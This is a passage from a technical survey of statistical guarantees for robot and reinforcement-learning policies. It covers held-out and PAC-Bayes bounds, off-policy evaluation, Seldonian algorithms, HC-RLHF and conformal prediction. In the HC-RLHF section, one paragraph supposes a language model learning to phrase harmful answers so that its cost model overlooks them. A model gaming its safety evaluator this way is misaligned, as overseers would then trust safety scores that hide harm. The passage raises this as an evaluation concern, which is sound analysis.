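All these bounds concern an average over environments. A success rate of 90 per cent could mean that the robot occasionally fails in every warehouse, or that it works perfectly in nine warehouses and never in the tenth. The difference matters to someone about to install the robot in one warehouse for several years. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) therefore bounds the share of new tasks on which a policy reaches a required performance $B$, where a task is again a whole environment, possibly with its own goal.

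The method is a held-out bound with two levels. The evaluator draws $n$ new tasks and runs the policy many times in each. The rollouts in each task give a lower confidence bound on the policy's performance there, and this bound is wrong with probability at most $\beta$. For pass-or-fail rollouts, it is the Clopper-Pearson bound. A task passes if its lower bound is at least $B$. The evaluator then needs to find the largest share $\varepsilon$ of bad tasks, meaning tasks whose true performance is below $B$, that is compatible with the results.

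When every sampled task passes, their equation for $\varepsilon$ rearranges to

$$\frac{\delta}{n+1}=\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\beta)>j]+\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\varepsilon)\le j],$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ is a binomial count from $n$ trials with probability $p$. The right-hand side adds up two ways to be wrong. More than $j$ of the per-task bounds may be false, or the sample may happen to contain $j$ or fewer bad tasks even though a share $\varepsilon$ of all tasks is bad. Dividing $\delta$ by $n+1$ lets the evaluator try every value of $j$ and keep the best result.

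Take 200 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each, $\beta=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.01$. The left-hand side is 0.0000498. With $j=0$, the first probability is 0.0198, which is already far too large. With $j=1$ it is 0.000196, still too large. With $j=2$ it falls to 0.0000013, leaving 0.0000485 for the second probability. So $\varepsilon$ solves

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{200}+200\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{199}+19{,}900\,\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)^{198}=0.0000485,$$

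which gives $\varepsilon=0.0715$. With 99 per cent confidence, the policy meets the requirement on at least 92.85 per cent of new tasks. The remaining 7.15 per cent are uncertified, after 200,000 rollouts and without a single task failing.

More rollouts would not help much, because they provide no information about tasks outside the sample. They would only tighten the lower bound on the success rate for each sampled task. If all 1,000 rollouts in a task succeed, that bound is 99.1 per cent, and 10,000 successes would raise it to 99.9. Even if the evaluator knew the exact success rate on all 200 tasks, the formula would leave 4.8 per cent uncertified. The ordinary zero-failure bound for 200 trials, which does not correct for the choice of $j$, would leave 2.3 per cent.

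Fixing $\beta$ at $10^{-8}$ before the test makes $j=0$ feasible and cuts $\varepsilon$ from 7 to 4.9 per cent. It lowers the bound for a task with 1,000 successes only slightly, from 99.1 to 98.2 per cent. Reducing $\varepsilon$ further requires more tasks, and reaching 1 per cent would take nearly 1,200.

If new tasks are as easy to obtain as new rollouts, and an average over tasks is enough, running each task once is better. After 200,000 successes in 200,000 different tasks, a rollout in another new task has at most a 0.0023 per cent chance of failing, again with 99 per cent confidence. Schnitzer and colleagues note that this simpler guarantee can use only one rollout per task, because repeated rollouts in one task are not independent draws. This guarantee also can't show whether failures are concentrated in a few tasks.

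The method was tested on simulated walking and running robots whose mass and size varied, on a robot navigating between coloured zones, and on a small grid world. The certificates used 50 to 200 tasks and stayed below the performance estimated from 10 million rollouts in each domain.

### Learning from one dependent stream

An agent that keeps learning still fits this scheme if its experience divides into separate tasks. *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) relates the agent's generalisation to the number of earlier tasks it keeps in memory. The harder case is an agent that learns in a single environment, where each state depends on the one before.

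Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, handle the dependence through the mixing time $\tau$. This is roughly the number of steps after which the state no longer depends noticeably on where the agent started. Their bound concerns the discounted return, a sum of rewards in which a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one. For $T$ rollouts of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the true expected return is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no lower than the estimated return minus

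$$\sqrt{\frac{R_{\max}^2(1-\gamma^{2H})}{T(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Zitouni and colleagues used 100 rollouts of 500 steps, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.1$, so the return is at most about 99 times $R_{\max}$. If the divergence were zero, the penalty would be 1.2 times $R_{\max}$ for a mixing time of 1 and 36 times $R_{\max}$ for a mixing time of 1,000. At the longer mixing time, a divergence of only 20 would make the bound vacuous. They keep the divergence small by regularly moving the prior towards the current policy and collecting new rollouts for the next bound. On four simulated robots, the certified returns rose along with measured performance during training.

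A weakness of the bound is that the mixing time is unknown. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the rewards stop being correlated, cross-check it against other signals and keep the largest estimate so far. Although an overestimate only loosens the bound, an underestimate can make it false, and $\delta$ does not cover that risk. Each certificate also has only 90 per cent confidence, and a run of a million steps produces about 50 of them, so up to five could be expected to be false even if the mixing time were right.

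The proof also seems to have a gap. The method evaluates one policy using rollouts from another. It multiplies each rollout's return by an importance weight, the ratio of the rollout's probabilities under the two policies. Changing one action changes this weight, so it can alter the contribution of every reward in the rollout, but the proof allows for a change no larger than one discounted reward. Allowing for the full change would make the penalty about 300 times as large and the certificates vacuous.

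Treating each rollout as one data point would avoid both difficulties, since the rollouts start afresh and are independent. If the weighted returns are clipped to the same range, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 11 times $R_{\max}$ for 100 rollouts, before any complexity penalty. This requires no estimate of a mixing time, which is needed only for a system that never resets. With either approach, the guarantee covers new rollouts in the same environment, so it is narrower than those of Majumdar and colleagues or Schnitzer and colleagues.

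### Staying close to a policy already shown safe

Every held-out bound requires running the new policy, which is a problem if a failure during testing would do harm. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) bounds the failure rate of a new policy before its first rollout, using a base policy that has already been tested. It requires that, in every state, the new policy's probability density for each action be at most $\alpha$ times the base policy's.

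The probability of a particular rollout is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses. The responses are the same for both policies, so over $T$ steps no rollout can become more than $\alpha^T$ times as probable. This includes all the rollouts that end in failure, and hence

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}\le\varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^{T}.$$

The evaluator needs no model of the environment, but the bound grows exponentially with episode length. Cloete and colleagues tested a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. About 10,000 rollouts of the base policy gave a bound of 0.9 per cent on its failure rate. Even with episodes limited to 21 steps, the new policy's bound reached 10 per cent at $\alpha=1.12$ and became vacuous at about 1.25. With 100 steps, an $\alpha$ of only 1.023 would increase the bound tenfold.

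The agent gained little from this freedom, reaching the goal only about 2 per cent faster at $\alpha=1.12$. When Cloete and colleagues ran each new policy for 1,000 test episodes, they obtained bounds of around 2.5 per cent over the whole range in which the advance bound rose to 100 per cent. Testing is clearly better wherever the evaluator can tolerate failures. The advance bound is useful mainly for making a first small change on real equipment.

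### What real-robot trials have shown

Most of the results so far come from simulators, where a rollout of the ground vehicle took a hundredth of a second. On real hardware, a person often has to reset the scene for each rollout. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals.

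Some recent evaluations report confidence intervals for success rates. *HAF-VLA* (2026), on controlling humanoid robots, ran 10 rollouts per method and task, and a baseline policy that succeeded in three of them had an interval of 11 to 60 per cent. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) used 30 rollouts per task. Its policy seated a gear correctly in 25 of them (interval 66.4 to 92.7 per cent), while the best competing method succeeded in 11 (21.9 to 54.5 per cent). These results are enough to distinguish the two methods, but the better one's failure rate could still be anywhere from about one in fourteen to one in three.

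| Robot and task | Real trials | Successes | Lower limit on success rate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, baseline policy on one task | 10 | 3 | 11% | Wilson, two-sided 95% |
| Drone avoiding obstacles | 20 | 18 | 71.7% | Exact, one-sided 95% |
| Arm seating a gear | 30 | 25 | 66.4% | Wilson, two-sided 95% |
| Arm pouring ice, no distracting object | 50 | 38 | 64.1% | Randomised exact, one-sided 95% |

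(The Wilson interval is an approximation, so its true confidence can fall somewhat below 95 per cent.)

All four limits are nonvacuous and would help someone choose a policy for further development, but none would satisfy a buyer who needs the robot to work 95 per cent of the time. Even a perfect record would not have been enough, because 20 successes in 20 trials still allow a failure rate of up to 13.9 per cent, and 50 in 50 allow up to 5.8 per cent (*Physical AI*, 2026).

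*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports a much larger evaluation, with nearly 2,700 real rollouts across several policies and tasks. A quality check of about 27 per cent of the rollouts led to corrections in five of those checked, which implies an error rate of roughly 0.7 per cent in the records. Errors at that rate are harmless when policies fail a third of the time, but they would matter a great deal to anyone trying to certify a failure rate of one in a thousand.

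The number of trials also overstates how much such tests reveal about new environments. Fifty rollouts at one bench, with the same cup and lighting, are all rollouts of a single task in Schnitzer and colleagues' sense, so they support a claim only about that bench. A claim about kitchens in general needs a sample of kitchens, and none of the evaluations in the table used one.

### What simulation buys

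Simulation can generate many environments with almost no effort, but applying the resulting guarantee to a real robot requires assuming that simulated failures match real ones. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) trains policies and computes their guarantees entirely in simulation, then runs the policies on a real arm without further training. Those guarantees do not automatically hold for the policies' performance on the real arm.

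One way to account for differences between training and deployment environments is to widen the bound. Majumdar and colleagues allow the deployment distribution to differ from the training distribution by up to a chosen KL divergence. In their example, the obstacles' average radius grew by 11 centimetres, and the allowed divergence was 0.082. With 10,000 training environments, the bound on the collision rate rose from 6.6 to 18.5 per cent, while the measured rate rose only from 5.6 to 8.0 per cent. More data would hardly lower the bound, which would still be about 17 per cent even if the collision rate in training environments were known to be exactly 5.6 per cent. They could calculate the divergence because they had designed both distributions, but nobody can calculate it between a simulator's environments and real kitchens.

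Using simulation to train the prior is safer. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models* (2021) trains a prior on artificially generated environments and computes the PAC-Bayes bound from real ones. Unrealistic artificial environments make the prior worse and the bound looser, but the bound remains valid.

Simulation can also reduce the number of real trials in a held-out test. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), the evaluator runs a few real trials, reproduces each one in the simulator, and uses the average difference between the paired outcomes to correct the success rate from a much larger set of simulated trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same method and assigns about nine tenths of the permitted error probability to the correction and the rest to the simulated average, because the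 correction is estimated from the few real trials.

The correction helps only if the simulator predicts the outcomes of individual trials. Suppose the real and simulated success rates are both 80 per cent. The variance of a real outcome is then 0.16, and the variance of the difference between real and simulated outcomes equals the share of trials in which they differ. The outcomes must therefore match in more than 84 per cent of trials for the correction to be more precise than the real trials alone. If the simulator had the right success rate but its outcomes were unrelated to the real ones, they would match in only 68 per cent of trials, and the variance would be 0.32, twice that of a real outcome.

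The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real rollouts. It estimates that using a simulator can reduce the number of real rollouts by up to a quarter, to about 75 in this case, when simulated and real outcomes are highly correlated, but saves none when the correlation is near zero.

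## Showing from logged data that a new policy is no worse than the old

Anyone who wants to replace a policy already in use has a record of what it observed, what it did and how things turned out, without having to collect extra data. Off-policy evaluation uses this record to estimate how a different policy would have performed, without running it. The usual aim is only to show that the new policy does at least as well as the old one, whose faults the owner has already accepted.

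### One candidate, one test

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned this aim into a procedure. The user chooses a required level of performance, typically the old policy's own, and a confidence parameter $\delta$. The algorithm uses a fifth of the logged rollouts to search for one candidate policy, favouring policies predicted to pass the test that follows. It then computes a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the other four fifths. If the bound reaches the required level, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in place.

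The bound is computed on held-out data, so it needs no penalty for the number of policies the algorithm searched. The probability of approving a policy worse than the old one is at most $\delta$. If the algorithm returns "no solution found", the candidate may be worse, or there may have been too little data to tell.

The owner can repeat the procedure as new logs arrive, but the guarantee weakens with each round. After $k$ rounds, the probability of at least one bad approval is guaranteed only to be at most $k\delta$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives this bound as a correction to the original paper, which had claimed $2\delta$ for any number of rounds. With $\delta=0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 1 after twenty rounds and is then vacuous.

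### Reweighting a rollout

The logs show how the old policy performed, and the test needs the performance of the new one. Importance weights make the conversion. Let $\tau$ be a rollout in which the policy took action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at each of $T$ steps, and let $R(\tau)$ be its total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write $\pi_e$ for the new policy and $\pi_b$ for the behaviour policy, the one that produced the logs. As in SPoRt's bound, the environment's responses are the same for both, so they cancel in the ratio and leave only the action probabilities:

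$$w(\tau)=\frac{\Pr(\tau|\pi_e)}{\Pr(\tau|\pi_b)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Averaging $w(\tau)R(\tau)$ over rollouts of the old policy gives

$$\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau|\pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau|\pi_e)}{\Pr(\tau|\pi_b)}\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau|\pi_e)\,R(\tau),$$

which is the new policy's expected return. Nobody needs a model of the environment. The evaluator does need to know the probability with which the old policy chose each logged action, and the old policy must have varied its actions. If it never tried something that the new policy does, the estimate comes out too low on average, so a lower bound remains valid but may be useless.

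The difficulty is that the weights can be very large. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) examined a 20-step version of Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. Some actions were nearly three times as probable under the new policy as under the old. These ratios multiply over the 20 steps, so the largest possible weighted return was more than a billion. The average was only 0.191, and the largest in 100,000 rollouts was about 316.

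With so wide a range, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about −5.8 million for a quantity that can't be negative. The remedy was to cap each weighted return at a constant $c$. Capping can only lower an average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. Write $Y_i$ for the smaller of $c$ and the $i$-th weighted return, $\bar Y$ for the mean of these and $V$ for their sample variance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected return is at least

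$$\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

This is an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance found in the data, whereas Hoeffding's inequality uses the worst-case variance. The range now affects the bound only through the cap $c$, in a term that shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. The evaluator uses a twentieth of the data to choose $c$ and the rest to compute the bound. For the Mountain Car rollouts, the best $c$ was about 100 and the bound was 0.154, reasonably close to the average of 0.191. Without the cap, the same type of bound gave −129,703.

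### How the horizon uses up the data

Capping limits the damage from extreme weights but cannot restore information the logs lack. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two actions, and the new one chooses the first 66 per cent of the time. This is a mild change, and the squared ratio averages about 1.1 at each step. If the steps behave alike, the average squared weight of a rollout of $T$ steps is $1.1^T$, or about 117 for 50 steps and 13,800 for 100.

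A common summary of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is roughly the number of rollouts of the new policy that would have been as informative. Since the weights average 1, it is close to $n$ divided by the average squared weight. A million logged rollouts of 50 steps are therefore worth about 8,500 fresh ones, and a million rollouts of 100 steps are worth about 73. The figure can also flatter the data. The rollouts with enormous weights are rare under the old policy, and a log that happens to contain none of them will show a reassuring effective sample size.

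One-step decisions are much easier because they involve a single ratio rather than a product of ratios. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) points out that the estimates still vary widely when the old policy seldom took the logged actions.

Reweighting takes especially many rollouts when the aim is to show the low failure rates that matter in safety work. Suppose all the logged 50-step rollouts succeeded. With fresh rollouts, 299 successes would be enough to show a failure rate of at most 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With logged rollouts, each success counts as $w$ instead of 1, and these weights have a variance of about 116 even though every rollout succeeded. By the formula above, without the cap and its term, it would take about 8.6 million logged rollouts to reach the same 1 per cent.

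### Where the method has given usable numbers

Online advertising produces many short episodes. For their main experiment in off-policy evaluation, Thomas and colleagues trained a simulator on records from the website of a Fortune 50 company. At each of 20 steps, a policy chose between two classes of advertisement, and the visitor rarely clicked. The old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per episode and a proposed replacement about 0.086. With 2 million episodes from the old policy, the 95 per cent lower bound for the replacement was 0.077. At that confidence level, the bound guaranteed an improvement of just under 1 per cent, while the true improvement was about 12 per cent. With 5 million episodes, the bound rose to 0.0803.

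The real website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so 2 million rollouts was a realistic amount. But if clicks are roughly independent, running the new policy and applying the same formula to its rollouts would have shown an improvement after only about 33,000.

The full improvement procedure needed far less data than the advertising test, partly because it searches for a policy that can be certified from the available logs, whereas the advertising test evaluated a policy proposed by another algorithm. On Mountain Car, Thomas and colleagues obtained approved improvements from 900 rollouts, or from 400 when the search used cross-validation to avoid overfitting. The procedure made no wrong approvals in a small grid world or a second advertising problem, and its rate of wrong approvals on Mountain Car was below 0.6 per cent, where up to 5 per cent was allowed.

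All of this assumes that the environment will keep behaving as it did when the data was logged. Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) say in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* that this assumption is typically false, particularly in digital marketing. A tighter bound requires more data, but collecting 5 million rollouts takes longer than collecting 2 million, so the oldest rollouts are more likely to be out of date.

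The best-known medical example, also a simulation, comes from *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019), which generalises the procedure to a class called Seldonian algorithms. The user defines one or more measures of undesirable behaviour, separate from the algorithm's objective, and sets a limit on each. The algorithm must keep the probability of returning a solution that violates any of these limits below a chosen $\delta$, and may return no solution.

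They applied this to insulin doses before meals for type 1 diabetes. A standard formula sets the dose from the patient's blood sugar and the size of the meal, using two personal constants that a doctor has to estimate. The doctor gives a range for each constant, and the old policy draws a random pair from those ranges every morning. The algorithm considered 27 replacements, each drawing pairs from a different part of those ranges, a quarter the size of the original area. It could adopt one only with 95 per cent confidence that a score for low blood sugar would not get worse for that patient.

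The design avoids the long product of ratios because the only random choice each day is the morning draw. A day's weight is 4 if the pair fell in the candidate's quarter and 0 otherwise, so the effective sample size is a quarter of the days recorded, or 45 for 180 days. If the policy had drawn a new pair before each of three daily meals, the average squared weight would have been $4^3=64$, and the effective sample size for 180 days would have been less than three.

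In 200 simulated trials on one virtual patient, the Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an acceptable change after a month of data and always did after about 180 days. It never made low blood sugar worse, whereas an otherwise similar algorithm without the safety test often did when it had little data. By about day 75, however, the algorithm without the test was also safe at least 95 per cent of the time, and the Seldonian algorithm began to find acceptable changes regularly at roughly the same point. So the test helped mainly by preventing changes during the first ten weeks.

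### Ways to need less data

The bounds in the insulin result come from Student's t-test, which treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed. This approximation becomes accurate as the sample grows, but no theorem shows that 45 effective days are enough. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data thousands of times, are also only approximate for finite samples. Thomas and colleagues call procedures of this kind "semi-safe". These approximations greatly reduce the data needed. With the bootstrap, their procedure could approve improvements from as few as 50 rollouts.

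When a t-test is used to compute a lower bound on importance-weighted returns, its error tends to be on the safe side. A sample that misses the rare large values has too low an average, so the lower bound is too low as well. For the same reason, an upper bound on a harm with rare large values tends to be too low, which is dangerous.

Doubly robust estimates reduce the variance by bringing in a learned model. For a single decision in situation $x$, with logged action $A$ and outcome $Y$, the estimated value of action $k$ is

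$$\mu(k,x)+\frac{\mathbf 1[A=k]}{\pi_b(k|x)}\,\bigl(Y-\mu(k,x)\bigr),$$

where $\mu$ is the model's prediction and $\mathbf 1[A=k]$ is 1 if the logged action was $k$ and 0 otherwise. The weight now multiplies only the model's error, which is small if the model is good. A bad model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided that the logged probabilities are correct and the model was fitted on other data. In Mountain Car tests, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that this estimate could approve policies further from the old one than plain importance weighting could, with no apparent loss of safety. Its bound was the estimate minus a chosen number of standard errors, so that guarantee is approximate too.

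Another approach restricts the new policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced SPIBB, which copies the old policy wherever the logs contain too few examples of an action in a given state, and optimises only where examples are plentiful. It avoids long products of weights by estimating a model of the environment from counts. This requires the states to be few enough to count, which rules out camera images and free text. The paper also tested the procedure of Thomas and colleagues for comparison, but at a confidence of only 10 per cent or none at all, which suggests that at 95 per cent the procedure would seldom have approved a new policy on those problems.

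Splitting the logs between search and test is wasteful when effects are small, because the policy that looks best on one part often fails on the other. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses all the data for both purposes. It adds random noise to each candidate's lower bound and shortlists the candidates that still look acceptable. The noise limits each record's influence on the shortlist, which limits how far the search can bias the test. The final bounds then have to correct only for the shortlist, but they must use a slightly smaller error allowance (about 8 per cent instead of 10 in the paper's experiments).

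Cho and colleagues tested 2,949 policies for deciding which users of a consumer service should get text messages. A new policy had to retain users at least as well as the old one without raising costs by more than half. With 12,000 records and bounds valid at any sample size, the SNPL method approved a new policy in 99.3 per cent of runs. Data splitting and correcting for all 2,949 candidates each did so in at most 34 per cent.

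The noisy search probably contributed little to the result. With the published settings, a shortlist of ten and 12,000 records, the noise averages at least 29 in size and is added to lower bounds that cannot exceed 1, so the shortlist must have been close to a random draw. A random shortlist could still do well because the developers had built the candidates from more than a million other records, and many of the candidates were presumably good. On synthetic data with clearer effects, SNPL approved a change in about 20 per cent of runs with either 500 or 2,500 candidates, while correcting for every candidate led to approval in 54 to 63 per cent. The guarantee still holds, since a random shortlist can't bias a test, but a developer could get much the same benefit by naming ten policies in advance.

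| Setting | Logged data | Outcome | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, 20 steps, simulated | 2 million rollouts | At least 0.077 clicks, against 0.0765 | Valid at any sample size |
| Mountain Car, capped weights | 400 to 900 rollouts | Improvement approved | Valid at any sample size |
| Mountain Car, bootstrap | 50 rollouts | Improvement approved | Approximate |
| Insulin doses, simulated | 30 to 180 days | Approved sometimes at 30 days, always at 180 | Approximate |
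| Text messages, one step | 12,000 records | Approved in 99.3% of runs | Valid at any sample size |

Another version of SNPL uses doubly robust estimates and a normal approximation. It needs only about a thousand records to approve changes regularly, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

### Safety constraints in language-model fine-tuning

A developer can evaluate a new language model by giving it stored prompts and reading its answers, without exposing any user to them. This avoids reweighting old answers, which would suffer from the problem of the horizon because each token is an action and an answer can run to hundreds of tokens.

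*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents a Seldonian algorithm built on this basis, called HC-RLHF. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. HC-RLHF uses two such models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. It trains the language model to maximise reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold. The cost model then scores the trained model's answers to held-out prompts. The algorithm returns the trained model if a t-test puts the upper bound on its average cost at or below the threshold, and otherwise returns no solution.

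They tested HC-RLHF on three small open-weight models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 runs with $\delta=0.1$, none returned a model whose average cost exceeded the threshold on a large held-out set. If the runs can be treated as independent, the failure rate is at most 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, just below the 10 per cent that the guarantee allows. In a second experiment, with 4,000 prompts in the safety test, HC-RLHF met all five thresholds tried, while an earlier method without a safety test missed the two strictest. Each method was run only once per threshold.

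The bound applies to the average score that one cost model would give to answers to prompts like those in the test, not to the rate of harmful answers. If harmless answers scored −10 and harmful ones +10, a threshold of 0 on the average would allow half of all answers to be harmful.

The threshold has no fixed meaning either. The cost model learns only from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, and its fit depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score would therefore leave the fit unchanged, but could turn a pass into a fail. Chittepu and colleagues removed the extra training terms that the earlier method used to push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) report in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that even with safety labels, training cost models to rank answers correctly can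 lead them to give unsafe scores to answers that people had labelled safe. They also find that the scores often depend more on superficial keywords than on meaning.

A more basic worry is that the language model was trained to lower the same score that is later used to evaluate it. If it learned to phrase harmful answers in a way the cost model overlooks, it would do so on the held-out prompts too, and adding prompts would only tighten a bound on the wrong quantity. Some outside evidence suggests that this did not happen on a large scale. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than those of the model before reinforcement learning in 85 cases and more harmful in 7. But this comparison between two models puts no limit on how often HC-RLHF's answers are harmful.

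People would have to check some of the answers to get such a limit. Bazinet and colleagues bounded a network's error through a surrogate's error and the rate of disagreement, and the same reasoning works here:

$$\Pr(\text{harmful})\le\Pr(\text{judge flags the answer})+\Pr(\text{harmful and not flagged}).$$

The first term takes only computing time to estimate. For the second, people have to read a random sample of the new model's unflagged answers. They can't use older answers, because training may have changed which harms the judge misses. If they read 1,000 answers and find none harmful, the second term is at most 0.3 per cent, however many prompts the automatic test used.

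## Guarantees obtained by letting the system abstain

The bounds so far evaluate the policy as it is. A robot that picks the wrong action 38 per cent of the time will fail any reasonable test, and more data will only confirm the failure. But if the robot can roughly identify the hard cases, it can pass them to a person and act alone on the rest. A few hundred labelled cases are then enough to decide when it should ask for help and to guarantee a limit on how often the robot and the person together make mistakes.

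### Conformal prediction, step by step

The usual tool is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. It turns a model's confidence, however unreliable, into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it in KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in everyday language. For example, someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model proposes four next actions, KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each option a probability.

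Calibration starts with $n$ scenarios in which a person has marked the right option. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that option. For a permitted failure rate $\varepsilon$, the evaluator takes the $k$-th smallest score, $q$, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\varepsilon)$ rounded up. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least $1-q$. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

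With 400 scenarios and a permitted failure rate of 15 per cent, $k$ is 341. Suppose the 341st smallest score is 0.8, so the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which one. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, the robot goes ahead without asking.

This works because the new scenario's score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or 85.04 per cent, and whenever it does, the right option is in the set. In general, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, put it, the set $C(X)$ for a new case $X$ with right answer $Y$ satisfies

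$$1-\varepsilon\le\Pr(Y\in C(X))\le 1-\varepsilon+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The argument needs the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but cases from before and after a change in use generally are not.

The 85 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets, and the coverage from any one set will be somewhat above or below it. With 400 scenarios, the evaluator can be 99 per cent confident only that coverage is at least about 80.6 per cent. Ren and colleagues wanted 99 per cent confidence that coverage was at least 85 per cent, which requires a more cautious threshold. By the same formula, that threshold is the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, and the average coverage is 89 per cent.

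### How often the robot had to ask

In an office kitchen, a real robot with this target chose an acceptable plan in 87 per cent of scenarios, compared with 62 per cent for the same language model without help. The robot asked for help in 67 per cent of scenarios. If it had asked only when its first choice was wrong, it could have achieved the same improvement by asking in 25 per cent.

The robot succeeded at 76 per cent of tasks, below the 85 per cent target. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out, so dropped objects don't count as violations.

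The guarantee also applies to all scenarios taken together, including those in which a person made the choice. The robot acted alone in about a third of all scenarios. If all the wrong plans came from that third, the robot would have been wrong in about 39 per cent of the cases it handled alone, and the guarantee would still hold.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues treat each whole task as one data point, just as Majumdar and colleagues treat each environment as one. They score a task by the step at which the model gave the right option its lowest probability. In a food-sorting task with a 75 per cent target, the robot planned correctly in 76 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 41 per cent without help. It asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials, so someone had to stay nearby almost all the time.

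The guarantee holds even with a poor language model, but the system then asks more questions. When Ren and colleagues switched the model to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options whatever they were, plans were still right 87 per cent of the time, but the rate of asking rose from 67 to 86 per cent.

### Bounding other risks

Leaving out the right option is only one kind of failure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has a maximum $B$ and never rises as a threshold $\lambda$ becomes more cautious. The evaluator chooses the least cautious $\lambda$ for which

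$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\varepsilon,$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration case $i$. The extra $B$ stands for the new case, whose loss is unknown but can't be larger. The expected loss on the new case is then at most $\varepsilon$.

Like the basic coverage formula, this guarantee holds on average. In one test, a model marked polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10 per cent limit, the loss averaged 9.87 per cent over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45 per cent of the splits exceeded the limit. A hospital calibrates once, so it may well want more assurance than a guarantee on average.

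*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) instead gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. It starts from a fixed list of thresholds, tests the hypothesis that each one's true risk is above $\varepsilon$, and keeps the thresholds for which the test rejects this hypothesis on the calibration data. A correction for multiple tests keeps the probability below $\delta$ that any accepted threshold has a true risk above $\varepsilon$. For pass-or-fail losses, the test can be the exact binomial calculation behind the Clopper-Pearson bound, so the method amounts to a held-out bound for each threshold. It works even if the loss does not fall steadily as the threshold becomes more cautious, but it may find no acceptable threshold.

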